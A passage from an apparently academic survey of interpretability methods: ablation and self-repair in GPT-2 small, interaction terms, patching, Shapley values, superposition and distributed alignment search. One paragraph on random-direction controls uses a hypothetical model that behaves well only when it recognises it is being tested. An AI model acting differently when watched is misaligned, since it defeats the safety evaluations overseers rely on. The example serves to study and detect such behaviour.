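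McGrath and colleagues suggest approaching the question with Halpern's theory of actual causation. In one version of the theory, an investigator can remove a candidate cause while holding other parts at the values they actually had. Gong and colleagues tested repair this way. When the backups are held at their outputs from the intact network, removing the Name Movers causes a drop of 0.85, so the Name Movers count as causes even though an ordinary ablation hides most of their influence. A completely dormant backup does not count as a cause under this test, because removing it changes nothing while the Name Movers keep their actual outputs.

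The other answer is that an explanation of the behaviour has to include the backup. If someone says that GPT-2 small prefers "Mary" because of its Name Movers, a listener will reasonably expect the preference to disappear when they are removed, but it remains. Gong and colleagues argue that a causal explanation of a self-repairing model must describe how responsibility shifts when part of a circuit fails. In Mackie's formula, the backup belongs to *Y*, the other ways the effect could have come about. It is therefore part of the complete rule for when the behaviour occurs, even if it was not a cause on this occasion. Eliminating the behaviour requires disabling the backup too.

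The two answers are compatible if one concerns a single output and the other concerns the behaviour in general. But it can be difficult to decide which part is the backup. The formula in Gong and colleagues' proof, *q* + (1 − *q*)*b*, equals *q* + *b* − *qb*, which stays the same if *q* and *b* are swapped. The output stays at 1 whether only the "primary" heads or only the "backup" is removed, so the labels are interchangeable in that network. In a real network, a researcher has to compare the parts' contributions before and after a removal to tell a dormant part from one that was working in parallel.

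By that standard, the backups in GPT-2 small are only partly dormant. They supply 0.57 of the logit difference while the Name Movers are working, so on either answer they help cause it in the intact model. Removing all eight backups lowers the logit difference by 0.30, about as much as removing the three Name Movers (0.28).

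## Parts whose effects depend on one another

In Gong and colleagues' experiment on GPT-2 small, removing the three Name Movers together with the eight Backup Name Movers did 1.9 times as much damage as the heads' individual effects add up to. Such an excess comes from interactions. An interaction is the part of a joint ablation effect that the sum of the separate effects does not account for. For two parts A and B with ablation effects *E*(A) and *E*(B), it is

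$$I(A,B)=E(A,B)-E(A)-E(B).$$

An interaction also measures how much the effect of removing one part changes when the other is already missing, because *E*(A,B) − *E*(B) is the effect of removing A after B has been removed.

In the OR network, removing either head alone does not change the output, and removing both lowers it by 1, so the interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 = +1. In the AND network, removing either head or both lowers the output by 1, so the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. The ADDER network has an interaction of 0, like the causes that Mill called mechanical. The interaction is therefore positive when either part can replace the other, and negative when neither part works without the other.

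### Interactions among more than two parts

With three parts, the joint effect can contain something that no pair explains. To find it, a researcher subtracts the joint effects of the three pairs from the joint effect of all three parts. This subtracts each part's own effect twice, so the researcher adds it back once:

$$I(A,B,C)=E(A,B,C)-E(A,B)-E(A,C)-E(B,C)+E(A)+E(B)+E(C).$$

The same procedure, called inclusion and exclusion, works for a set *T* of any size:

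$$I(T)=\sum_{R\subseteq T}(-1)^{|T|-|R|}\,E(R),$$

where |*T*| is the number of parts in *T* and removing nothing has an effect of 0. For a single part, *I* is simply its ablation effect. The joint effect of any set is then exactly the sum of *I* over all the groups of parts inside it.

Suppose any one of three heads is enough to produce an answer. Removing one or two of them has no effect, and removing all three lowers performance by 1. Every pair then has an interaction of 0, and the three-way interaction is 1, so a researcher who tested every pair would conclude that none of the heads mattered. If all three heads are needed instead, every removal lowers performance by 1. Each pair then has an interaction of −1, but the three-way interaction is still 1, since 3 − 3 + 1 = 1. The sign of a three-way interaction, unlike that of a pairwise one, therefore doesn't show whether the parts are alternatives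 or are all needed.

A set of *n* parts has 2ⁿ − 1 − *n* interactions. Two parts have one, three have four, and the eleven Name Movers and backups have 2,036. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small have about 2 × 10⁴³.

A researcher who cares about only one head can avoid measuring most of the interactions. Gong and colleagues prove that when a set *S* is removed, the change in head *u*'s effect equals the sum of all interactions that include *u* and at least one member of *S*. After *S* is removed, *u*'s effect is the joint effect of *S* and *u* minus the joint effect of *S*. Both joint effects are sums of interactions, so the subtraction cancels every term without *u* and leaves *u*'s own effect plus its interactions with *S*. With the three Name Movers as *S*, each other head has seven such interactions: three with single Name Movers, three with pairs and one with all three. Removing the head once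 with the Name Movers present and once without them, then subtracting the first effect from the second, gives the sum of all seven.

Testing the 141 other heads this way takes two reference runs, plus two runs for each head, or 284 runs per sentence. Pairing each head with each Name Mover would take 423 joint ablations and would still miss the three-way and four-way terms. The drawback of using fewer runs is that positive and negative interactions can cancel in the sum.

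### What noising and denoising measure

Even an experiment that replaces only one activation can contain an interaction. The reason comes from causal mediation analysis, the statistical study of how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable, called the mediator. Pearl (2013) explains in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, first presented in 2001, that an experimenter can measure a direct effect by holding the mediator constant. But when effects do not simply add, holding variables constant cannot isolate the indirect effect, which passes through the mediator. The experimenter has to give the mediator the value it would have had under a different cause, as activation patching does in a network.

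Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, worked out what the two kinds of patching measure. Let *h* be a component's activation on the normal input and *h*′ its activation on the altered input. Let *r* and *r*′ be everything that travels around the component on each input, which they call the bypass. The measure of behaviour, Φ, then has four possible values, one for each pairing of *h* or *h*′ with *r* or *r*′.

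| Run | Bypass | Component | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal input | Normal | Normal | Φ(*r*, *h*) |
| Noising | Normal | Altered | Φ(*r*, *h*′) |
| Denoising | Altered | Normal | Φ(*r*′, *h*) |
| Altered input | Altered | Altered | Φ(*r*′, *h*′) |

The noising effect is the loss from altering the component in a normal run, Φ(*r*, *h*) − Φ(*r*, *h*′). The denoising effect is the gain from restoring it in an altered run, Φ(*r*′, *h*) − Φ(*r*′, *h*′). Subtracting the denoising effect from the noising effect gives

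$$\text{INT}=\Phi(r,h)-\Phi(r,h')-\Phi(r',h)+\Phi(r',h'),$$

and so

$$\text{noising effect}=\text{denoising effect}+\text{INT}.$$

In a denoising run the bypass carries only altered information, so any recovery must come through the component's own path. Noising measures this path plus INT, the mediated interaction, which is the amount by which a normal bypass strengthens or weakens the component's effect. Vaidvanathan and colleagues call the denoising effect the pure indirect effect and the noising effect the natural indirect effect. (Pearl had used "natural indirect effect" for what they call the pure one.)

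If head A is the component and head B is its bypass, the mediated interaction (INT) is A's effect with B working minus its effect without B. This is 0 − 1 = −1 in the OR network and 1 − 0 = +1 in the AND network. *I*(A,B) has the opposite signs because it subtracts in the opposite order.

The total effect of changing the input, Φ(*r*, *h*) − Φ(*r*′, *h*′), is the sum of the denoising effect, the mediated interaction and the pure direct effect, which is Φ(*r*, *h*′) − Φ(*r*′, *h*′). Sometimes the total effect comes entirely from the interaction. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example from Pearl and Mackenzie, in which a drug activates a protein and then attacks a disease together with it. Neither the drug nor the activated protein works against the disease alone, so the direct and indirect effects are both zero even though the patient recovers.

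A direct effect can also depend on the value at which the experimenter holds the mediator. In the AND network, changing B from 0 to 1 raises the output by 1 if A is held at 1, but has no effect if A is held at 0. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* describes how a four-part division by the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele handles this. It splits the pure direct effect into the effect with the mediator fixed at a chosen reference value and an interaction that corrects for that choice.

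### The route around every component

Each component of a transformer adds its output to the residual stream and leaves what was already there in place, so there is always a bypass around it. For an attention head, the bypass is the stream that the head read plus the outputs of the other heads in its layer. For an MLP block, it is the stream that the block read. When a researcher patches a component, later components respond to the sum of the patched output and the bypass, and their response to one can depend on the other.

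The mediated interaction is zero if the change of input leaves either the component or the bypass unchanged. It is also zero if the effects of these two changes on the rest of the network add, as they do for any linear response. Otherwise its size depends on how far the component's activation moves between the two inputs, how far the bypass moves, and how sharply the rest of the network's response curves. For a smooth response, Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that |INT| is at most the product of the two distances and the greatest curvature in the region between the four runs.

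For example, a response might square the sum of its inputs from the head and the bypass. If these inputs are 1 and 3 in the normal run and both 0 in the altered run, the output is 16 with both inputs normal, 9 with only the head's input altered, 1 with only the bypass's input altered, and 0 with both altered. The mediated interaction is 16 − 9 − 1 + 0 = 6, which is the product of the two changes (1 and 3) and the second derivative of the square (2). Moving the head only half as far would halve the interaction. In GPT-2 small, Vaidvanathan and colleagues gradually moved the activations of six heads from their normal to their altered values, and the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance.

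In some popular test cases for circuit-finding methods, the components hardly interact. Researchers often test these methods on small transformers compiled from known programs. These transformers store each variable in its own directions of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs, so the effects of a component and its bypass usually add. In 99 of 129 compiled programs, Vaidvanathan and colleagues found no mediated interaction above 0.00001 for any component or pair of inputs. A method can therefore recover these circuits perfectly and still fail on a trained model.

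### Two rankings of the same heads

Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked the attention heads of several models twice, once by noising effect and once by denoising effect. A rank correlation of 1 between the two rankings would mean that the interaction did not affect the order.

| Model | Task | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Subject-verb agreement | 0.996 |
| GPT-2 small | IOI, with the two names swapped | 0.919 |
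| GPT-2 small | Gender bias | 0.603 |
| GPT-2 small | Choosing a later year | 0.513 |
| GPT-2 small | IOI, with three unrelated names | 0.509 |
| GPT-2 medium | IOI, with three unrelated names | 0.15 |
| GPT-2 XL | Choosing a later year | 0.10 |

They attribute the differences to how similar the two prompts are. The prompts for subject-verb agreement differ only in whether one word is singular or plural, so neither the component nor the bypass changes much. The two IOI results for GPT-2 small are the best evidence for this, because only the altered sentences differ between them.

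Choosing very similar prompts reduces the interaction between parts, but it can also remove part of the mechanism from the test. For example, swapping the names in a prompt still leaves one name repeated, so the heads that detect repetition do much the same thing in both prompts. When Vaidvanathan and colleagues swapped names, none of the four induction heads in the IOI circuit was among the 26 heads with the highest noising effects. When they used three unrelated names, one of these induction heads ranked second.

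The figures below for individual heads show what each ranking misses. They are averages over 1,000 pairs of sentences with unrelated names, and the ranks run from 1 to 144.

| Head | Class | Noising effect (rank) | Denoising effect (rank) | Mediated interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name Mover | 0.29 (12) | 2.58 (1) | −2.28 |
| 9.6 | Name Mover | −0.47 (142) | 1.09 (2) | −1.56 |
| 10.10 | Backup Name Mover | 0.11 (20) | 0.48 (4) | −0.37 |
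| 8.6 | S-Inhibition | 1.21 (1) | −0.02 (133) | 1.24 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 1.08 (2) | 0.02 (19) | 1.06 |
| 3.0 | Duplicate Token | 0.54 (5) | 0.00 (63) | 0.54 |
| 10.7 | Negative Name Mover | −1.25 (144) | −1.61 (144) | 0.37 |

Noising underestimates the importance of the Name Movers. Head 9.6 has the second-highest effect when measured by denoising, but looks like one of the most harmful heads in the model when measured by noising. Four backup heads that behave like Name Movers also drop from ranks between 4 and 12 under denoising to ranks between 15 and 128 under noising.

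Ranking by the denoising effect, without the interaction, leads to a different mistake. Noising places all nine of the circuit's Duplicate Token, Induction and Previous Token heads in the top 26, but denoising places only head 5.5 there. These heads help the Name Movers choose between names. The altered sentence contains neither "Mary" nor "John", so restoring the signal about a repeated name cannot make a Name Mover copy either one. A Name Mover's own saved activation, by contrast, already contains "Mary".

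Vaidvanathan and colleagues therefore treat the mediated interaction as information about a head's role. They follow Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), whose *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction* made the same case for medicine, where statisticians often regard the interaction term as a nuisance. In the IOI circuit, Name Mover heads typically have a large negative interaction and a high denoising effect, while the heads that prepare their input typically have a positive interaction and a denoising effect near zero. This interpretation relies on what Wang and colleagues had already established about the heads. Vaidvanathan and colleagues warn that the interactions would be hard to interpret in a model whose heads do not fall into such distinct groups.

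### Removing more heads and losing less

The same study found that removing more of a network can do less damage. Replacing the activations of the 26 circuit heads with those from the altered sentence lowered the logit difference by 4.75. Replacing all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68, and did less damage than replacing the 26 on 860 of the 1,000 pairs. Replacing only the 118 heads outside the circuit lowered it by 1.44. The interaction between the two groups, which is their joint effect minus their separate effects, was therefore 3.68 − 4.75 − 1.44, or about −2.5.

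The other 118 heads therefore help the model while the circuit is working, but removing them after the circuit is gone raises the logit difference by 1.08. If the intact model's logit difference was near the 3.56 that Wang and colleagues measured, the model clearly preferred "John" without the circuit and had almost no preference without any heads. Some of the preference for "John" may come from the replacement values, which made the circuit heads supply information about other names. The remaining heads may have responded to that information rather than to the circuit's absence.

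All 36 pairs of an S-Inhibition head and one of the nine heads that prepare its input interacted negatively, as expected of successive steps. The strongest interaction was −0.50, between heads 8.6 and 5.5. Their separate effects add up to 2.30, but removing both has an effect of 1.79.

The backup heads were less uniform. With the Name Movers ablated, the effect of head 10.2 grew from 0.05 to 0.31, and head 11.2 went from harming the model by 0.36 to helping it by 0.24. But three of the four backup heads that behave most like Name Movers had about the same effect whether or not the Name Movers were ablated. Each of the three had a negative mediated interaction, which can be a sign of redundancy but cannot identify which other heads are responsible, because it compares a head with everything that bypasses it.

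A second task shows that interactions can correct an account of how components are connected. Given "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", GPT-2 small gives higher probability to endings above 32. Earlier researchers had described its early MLP blocks as mainly a chain, in which each block relies on those before it. A chain should produce negative interactions. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found negative interactions between the first block and each of the next three, but an interaction of +0.22 between the second and third. Removing one of these two reduced performance by 0.37, removing the other by 0.52, and removing both by 1.11. The two blocks can therefore partly compensate for each other.

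*Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) also measured interactions between pairs of sites in different layers of a pretrained model with 1.5 billion parameters, and these were too large to ignore.

### A link that mattered more than its neuron

In a very small network, researchers can trace a puzzling interaction to individual connections. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, used a network of 19 neurons and 51 connections that played the arcade game Space Invaders. They produced it with an algorithm that evolves both a network's wiring and its weights. Twelve input neurons received a compressed version of two successive frames, and six output neurons represented the possible actions. The network scored 337 on average, compared with 148 for random play.

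Fakhar and Hilgetag first removed every neuron and every connection, one at a time. Removing a connection from neuron 0 to itself did the most damage, but removing neuron 0 and all 11 of its connections, including that one, made little difference.

Neuron 0 represents the action of doing nothing. Input neuron −4 excites it, and its connection to itself inhibits it. When Fakhar and Hilgetag cut only the self-connection, neuron 0 became so active that the player often stood still. Cutting the input from neuron −4 as well restored the score, because neuron 0 was no longer overexcited. Removing the whole neuron cuts both connections at once, which is why it does so little harm.

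Neurologists call similar cases paradoxical lesion effects. In the Sprague effect, first observed in cats, damage to the visual cortex on one side of the brain impairs vision, and a second injury, to a midbrain structure on the other side, partly restores it. Many explanations of paradoxical lesion effects involve competition between brain regions. Fakhar and Hilgetag's network could not relearn anything after an injury, so competition between two output neurons was enough on its own to produce such an effect.

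The single removals that lowered the score most also tended to cause the largest changes in the correlations between neurons' activities. The two measures seemed to confirm each other, but both came from the same single removals, so their agreement did not reveal that the method was missing the role of neuron 0.

### Dividing credit with the Shapley value

To take joint removals into account, Fakhar and Hilgetag calculated each part's Shapley value, a concept from game theory for dividing the proceeds of cooperation. Start with every part ablated and restore the parts one at a time in a random order. Each part receives credit for the change in performance when it returns, and its Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. If *v*(*S*) is the network's performance with only the parts in *S* intact, part *i* has the value

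$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{R}\Big[v\big(S_i(R)\cup\{i\}\big)-v\big(S_i(R)\big)\Big],$$

where the sum runs over all *n*! orders *R*, and *Sᵢ*(*R*) contains the parts that come before *i*.

Lloyd Shapley showed in 1953 that only this rule satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the values add up to the difference between the performance of the intact network and its performance with every part ablated.
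- Symmetry: two parts that make the same difference to every combination of other parts have equal values.
- Null player: a part that never makes a difference has a value of zero.
- Additivity: if a measure of performance is the sum of two others, each part's value is the sum of its values for those two.

(Fakhar and Hilgetag use "additivity" for what others call efficiency.)

In the OR network, the first head to return raises the output from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing. Each head comes first in half of the orders, so each has a value of ½. In the AND network, the first head adds nothing and the second adds 1, so each value is again ½. The table also includes an ADDER network with equal weights and a simplified version of the game-playing network. In that version, A is the self-connection, B is the exciting input, and the network fails only when B is present without A.

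| Network | Cost of removing A | Cost of removing B | Cost of removing both | Interaction | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 | ½ | ½ |
| AND | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | ½ | ½ |
| Equal ADDER | ½ | ½ | 1 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| Self-connection and input | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | ½ | −½ |

The Shapley value gives both heads of the OR network credit that single removals would deny them. As a division of credit this seems fair, since the heads are interchangeable. But the values are identical in three networks that work in different ways. The reason is that the Shapley value splits every interaction equally among the parts involved:

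$$\phi_i=\sum_{T\ni i}\frac{I(T)}{|T|}.$$

For head A this is ½ in both the OR network (0 + ½) and the AND network (1 − ½), so it does not distinguish them. The interaction alone is not enough either, because it is −1 in both the AND network and the network in the last row. A researcher needs both the separate effects and the interaction to tell all four networks apart.

The signs in the last row match those in the full network, where the self-connection had a high positive value and the input from neuron −4 had a large negative one. Fakhar and Hilgetag also searched all pairs of connections for interactions, and the strongest was between these two. They call it synergy because they measure what parts contribute together rather than what is lost when they are removed.

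Fakhar and Hilgetag's analysis of neurons ranked neuron 0 first. They attribute this to its self-connection, but removing the neuron always removes the exciting input too, so the two connections can't fully explain its rank. Removing neuron 0 from the intact network does almost no harm, so its high average must come from networks already missing other neurons. The Shapley value gives weight to how a part behaves in heavily damaged networks, which may not be what a researcher wants to know about the intact one.

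In *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions*, Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues (2024) compare the parts of a network to the players in an orchestra. Each violinist has a small value because the others cover for a missing one, but the string section as a whole has a large one. They also show that a part's contribution may look nothing like its activity. In a network of 36 recurrent units trained to continue an irregular signal, one unit contributed substantially to the output even though its activity stayed between −0.0003 and 0.007.

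*Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Mixtral-8x7B, a language model with eight alternative MLP blocks, called experts, in each of its 32 layers. One expert in the first layer had by far the highest value. Removing it lowered average accuracy on arithmetic, language identification and capital cities by 16 per cent from 87.8 per cent, while removing the other seven experts in that layer together had no significant effect. Either the remaining expert can do the work of the seven, or the seven contribute little to these tasks. Dixit and colleagues interpret the result as a sign of redundancy, but the seven cannot be redundant only with one another, because removing them all would then have lowered accuracy.

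The model solved about 65 per cent of grade-school math problems. Removing the 70 experts with the lowest values for arithmetic reduced its accuracy by 14 per cent. Removing a single high-value expert reduced accuracy by about the same amount, and removing the top 40 reduced it to zero. The ranking therefore also held on new problems, though this test did not compare it with a ranking by single removals.

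### The cost of joint ablation

Calculating exact Shapley values for n parts requires the network's performance under all 2ⁿ combinations of intact and ablated parts. Zavaglia, Forkert and colleagues (2016), in *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping*, studied eight brain regions in each hemisphere, so they needed scores for 256 combinations per hemisphere. They had only 77 stroke patients for the left and 72 for the right, so they trained a statistical model on these patients to predict the score for every combination. The resulting Shapley values depend on how well the model predicts scores for combinations of injuries that no patient had.

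Researchers can create any combination of parts in an artificial network, so they usually take a random sample of orders. The average credit over the sample is an unbiased estimate of the Shapley value. Fakhar and Hilgetag sampled 1,000 orders of the neurons and 1,000 of the connections, which required testing about 70,000 combinations. For a head in the OR network, whose credit is 0 or 1 with equal probability, 1,000 orders give a standard error of about 0.016, and halving that error takes four times as many orders. In GPT-2 small, 1,000 orders of the 144 heads would require testing about 144,000 ablated networks on many sentences each. Zavaglia and colleagues consider sampling suitable for up to about 100 parts.

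Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, reduced the computation needed for larger networks by looking only for the most important neurons. Their method samples each neuron only until it is clear whether it belongs among the top *k*. It also stops removing neurons in a given order once performance has collapsed, and counts the remaining contributions as zero. This shortcut is valid only if removing more parts cannot improve a network that already fails. It could therefore miss two effects described earlier: in GPT-2 small, removing the other 118 heads once the circuit was gone raised the logit difference, and in the game-playing network, a second cut restored the score. *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (2026) still describes the exact calculation as computationally prohibitive and relies on the same kinds of sampling.

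Another approach is to follow paths through a network. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) divides the whole output of an image-classifying transformer among its paths. In each layer, a path goes through one of 12 heads or bypasses them along the residual stream. Two layers allow 13 × 13 = 169 paths and three allow 2,197, so the number of terms soon becomes unmanageable here too.

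The mediated interaction takes much less compute. For each pair of sentences, it needs two unpatched runs plus two patched runs per head, or 290 runs for GPT-2 small. A large value indicates that a head's effect depends on the rest of the network, so joint ablations may be worthwhile. A small value is less informative because interactions with different heads can cancel. For example, head 10.2 has a mediated interaction of only −0.07, yet its effect grows sixfold when the Name Movers are removed.

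## Information spread over many units

Measuring interactions shows how heads or neurons depend on one another. These parts are the easiest to remove, but they may not be the units the network computes with. Mueller and colleagues describe neurons as easy to list and test but often polysemantic, meaning that one neuron responds to several unrelated things. They give the example of a neuron that responds to capitalised words, animal names and one-digit numbers. Removing it would disturb how the model handles all three, but the model might still recognise animal names almost as well because many other neurons respond to them too.

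In a distributed representation, a pattern over many units carries a piece of information, and each unit also helps carry other information. If the pattern is a fixed set of proportions between the neurons' activations, it is a direction in activation space. A layer with *n* neurons has room for at most *n* directions at right angles to one another. A network can represent more than *n* features (properties of the input) by letting their directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. The overlap does little harm as long as only a few features are present at a time.

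### Two features and then three on two neurons

Suppose a layer has two neurons, and the network represents one feature along *v*₁ = (1, 1)/√2 and another along *v*₂ = (1, −1)/√2. Later components read each feature by taking the dot product of the activation *x* with the feature's direction. When only the first feature is on, with strength 1, *x* is about (0.71, 0.71), so the first reading is 1 and the second is 0.

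Zeroing the first neuron leaves (0, 0.71). The first reading falls to 0.5, and the second becomes −0.5 although that feature was off. To remove the first feature alone, a researcher subtracts the part of the activation that lies along its direction:

$$x' = x-(x\cdot v_1)\,v_1.$$

The table gives the two readings after each intervention.

| Intervention | Only the first feature on | Both features on |
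|---|---|---|
| None | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Zero the first neuron | 0.5 and −0.5 | 0 and 0 |
| Zero the second neuron | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 and 1 |
| Remove the first direction | 0 and 0 | 0 and 1 |

When both features are on, the activation is (1.41, 0), so zeroing the second neuron changes nothing and zeroing the first erases both features. A researcher who tested only such inputs would conclude that the first neuron alone represents both features, even though each feature uses both neurons equally.

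Removing one feature's direction leaves the other feature unchanged here because the two are at right angles. A plane can hold only two directions at right angles to each other, so a third feature must overlap with the others. For example, three features could lie 120 degrees apart, along *u*₁ = (1, 0), *u*₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and *u*₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). The dot product of any two is −0.5, so each feature that is on lowers the other two readings by half its strength. As long as only one feature is on, later neurons that respond only to positive readings can still distinguish which one it is.

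| Features on | Three readings before | Three readings after removing *u*₁ |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Second | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 0.75, −0.75 |
| Second and third | −1, 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0, 0 |

Removing *u*₁ flattens the plane into a line on which the second and third features point in opposite directions. When only the second feature is on, its reading falls by a quarter, even though the first feature was off. When the second and third are both on, they cancel, so removing the direction of an absent feature erases both features that were present. In general, removing *uᵢ* lowers the reading of feature *j* by (*x*·*uᵢ*)(*uᵢ*·*uⱼ*). In a real layer, each overlap may be much smaller than 0.5, but the removal can disturb many more features.

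### What each kind of removal assumes

Every way of removing a feature depends on an assumption about how the network represents it.

| What the researcher removes | Operation | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| A neuron | *xᵢ* ← 0 | The feature lies along that neuron's axis |
| A direction *v* | *x* − (*x*·*v*)*v* | The feature lies along one line, at right angles to the others |
| A subspace with perpendicular unit directions *v*₁, …, *vₖ* | *x* − Σ(*x*·*vᵢ*)*vᵢ* | The feature fits into these *k* dimensions, and nothing else that matters uses them |
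| A learned feature with strength *f* and direction *d* | *x* − *f d* | A separate network has found the right features and estimates their strengths correctly |

In each case the researcher can also insert an average, or a value from another input, where the table has zero.

Some features need more than one dimension. Mueller and colleagues mention that language models represent the days of the week around a circle. Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced, starting at the right-hand end of the horizontal axis. Removing the horizontal direction leaves only each day's height, but the heights all differ, so later layers could in principle still distinguish all seven days. A small ablation effect would then show only that the researcher had removed too few dimensions.

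The last row of the table describes sparse autoencoders, which Kendiukhov used to find features in Geneformer. A sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild each activation from a large set of directions, using only a few at a time:

$$x=b+\sum_i f_i\,d_i+e,\qquad f_i\ge 0.$$

Here *fᵢ* is the strength of feature *i*, *dᵢ* is its direction, *b* is a constant and *e* is whatever the autoencoder fails to rebuild. A researcher ablates feature *i* by subtracting *fᵢdᵢ* and leaving the other terms unchanged.

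This can avoid some of the damage in the example with three features. Suppose the autoencoder uses each positive reading as that feature's strength and sets negative readings to zero. When only the second feature is on, the first has a strength of 0, so ablating it changes nothing. But when the first and second are both on, each reading is 0.5 instead of 1, so ablating the first feature removes only half of it. The method therefore works best when few overlapping features are active together.

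An autoencoder also learns to reconstruct activations regardless of how later components use them, so researchers have to ablate its features to find out whether they affect the network's behaviour. Even features that do may not divide the network neatly by task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found that circuits of whole components were too general and that circuits of neurons varied too much between examples. Its preliminary results suggest that learned features don't solve both problems.

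Ablating a direction, like ablating a head, requires a matched control. Moving the activation in a random direction, as far as the ablation moves it, is a fairer control than ablating a random direction. In a space of 768 dimensions, a random direction contains on average only 1/768 of the activation's squared length, so removing it typically moves the activation by about 1/28 of its length. Removing a direction chosen for a concept may move it much further.

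Suppose safety testers suspect that a model behaves well only because it recognises that it is being tested. They find a direction that separates test prompts from ordinary ones and remove it, and the rate of harmful actions rises from 2 to 10 per cent. If equally large changes in random directions raise the rate only to 3 per cent, the result supports their suspicion. If random changes raise it to 9 per cent, general disturbance to the model could explain most of the increase.

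### Searching for a direction by its effect

A researcher can remove a model's heads one at a time, but cannot test every direction in its activations this way because there are infinitely many. One way to choose which directions to test is to train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a concept from the activations. Mueller and colleagues warn that a probe may find information that the network never uses. Head R in the Baconian table has the same weakness.

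Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues proposed in 2023, instead chooses directions by how changing them affects the output. It tests whether a network follows a proposed algorithm. In a standard example, the network receives two pairs of items and must answer yes if the items match in both pairs or in neither, and no otherwise. The proposed algorithm first compares the items within each pair, then compares the two results.

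In the base input A, A, B, C, the first pair is equal and the second is not, so the correct answer is "no". Suppose the algorithm runs on this input but uses the first-pair result from a source input whose first pair is unequal. Both results are then "unequal", so its answer changes to "yes". If the network follows this algorithm, transferring the corresponding part of its hidden state from the source run should change its answer too.

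DAS rotates the hidden states so that the chosen directions become separate coordinates, replaces the base's values on them with the source's, and rotates back. For a single unit direction *v*, this is

$$h' = h_{\text{base}}+\big[(h_{\text{source}}-h_{\text{base}})\cdot v\big]\,v.$$

Gradient descent then adjusts the rotation until the network's answers match the algorithm's as often as possible. The usual score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of new input pairs on which they match. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) repeated this experiment in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, choosing single neurons generally gave the worst scores. Rotations scored higher, though by a smaller margin in the third layer.

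### A path that the network normally leaves idle

A high score shows that changing a direction produces the predicted behaviour, but the network may not use that direction in normal operation. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network that has three hidden neurons and simply copies a number *x*. Its hidden activations and output are

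$$h=(x,0,x),\qquad y=2h_2+h_3.$$

The third neuron carries *x* to the output. The first neuron also holds *x*, but it is disconnected, so it doesn't affect the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it is always 0 but would affect the output if it changed.

Patching the direction *v* = (1, 1, 0)/√2 from an input of 5 into a run with an input of 1 changes the hidden activation from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Patching the third neuron also gives 5. The patch along *v* works because it carries the difference between the inputs from the disconnected neuron to the dormant one, something the network itself never does.

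Ablation is just as misleading here. Removing *v* turns (*x*, 0, *x*) into (*x*/2, −*x*/2, *x*), so the output becomes −*x* + *x* = 0. Zeroing the third neuron also makes the output 0. Both patching and ablation would therefore suggest that *v* carries the number to the output, although zeroing either the first or the second neuron alone changes nothing.

Makelov and colleagues then looked for such a direction in GPT-2 small, using the IOI task. They patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the two names. This patching should make the model prefer the repeated name. The S-Inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 pass information about the order to the Name Movers in later layers. The MLP block in layer 8 lies between them but contributes little to the proposed circuit. This block has 3,072 neurons and outputs 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its neurons' activations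 have no effect on the output.

| Patched part | Reduction in logit difference | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|
| All neurons in the layer 8 MLP block | −8% | 0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
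| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

A reduction of more than 100 per cent means that the model prefers the repeated name on average. The direction in the MLP block no longer looks important when compared with the whole block, which has a slight opposite effect. It also loses most of its effect without its disconnected part. The direction in the residual stream keeps most of its effect under the same test. Further evidence for it comes from a direction that Makelov and colleagues calculated without training on the model's answers. This is the direction that most strongly shifts the Name Movers' attention between the two names, and patching it reduced the logit difference by 111.5 per cent.

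Researchers found the same problem when locating facts. A patch along one direction is roughly equivalent to a small edit of the weights, so an edit can make a model give a new answer by activating a dormant path. This may explain why editing layers that did not seem to store a fact could still change it.

### The dispute over the word "illusion"

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) deny that such directions are illusions. They regard the directions as facts about how the network's activations are arranged, which a good method ought to find. They also argue that the test with the disconnected part can reject a faithful direction, and show this in the three-neuron network.

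The third neuron's direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into a disconnected part (0, −0.4, 0.8) and a connected part (0, 0.4, 0.2). When Wu and colleagues patched the connected part alone, the output rose from 1 to only 1.8, compared with 5 when they patched the whole direction. This test would count the third neuron as an illusion, even though it is the neuron that carries the signal.

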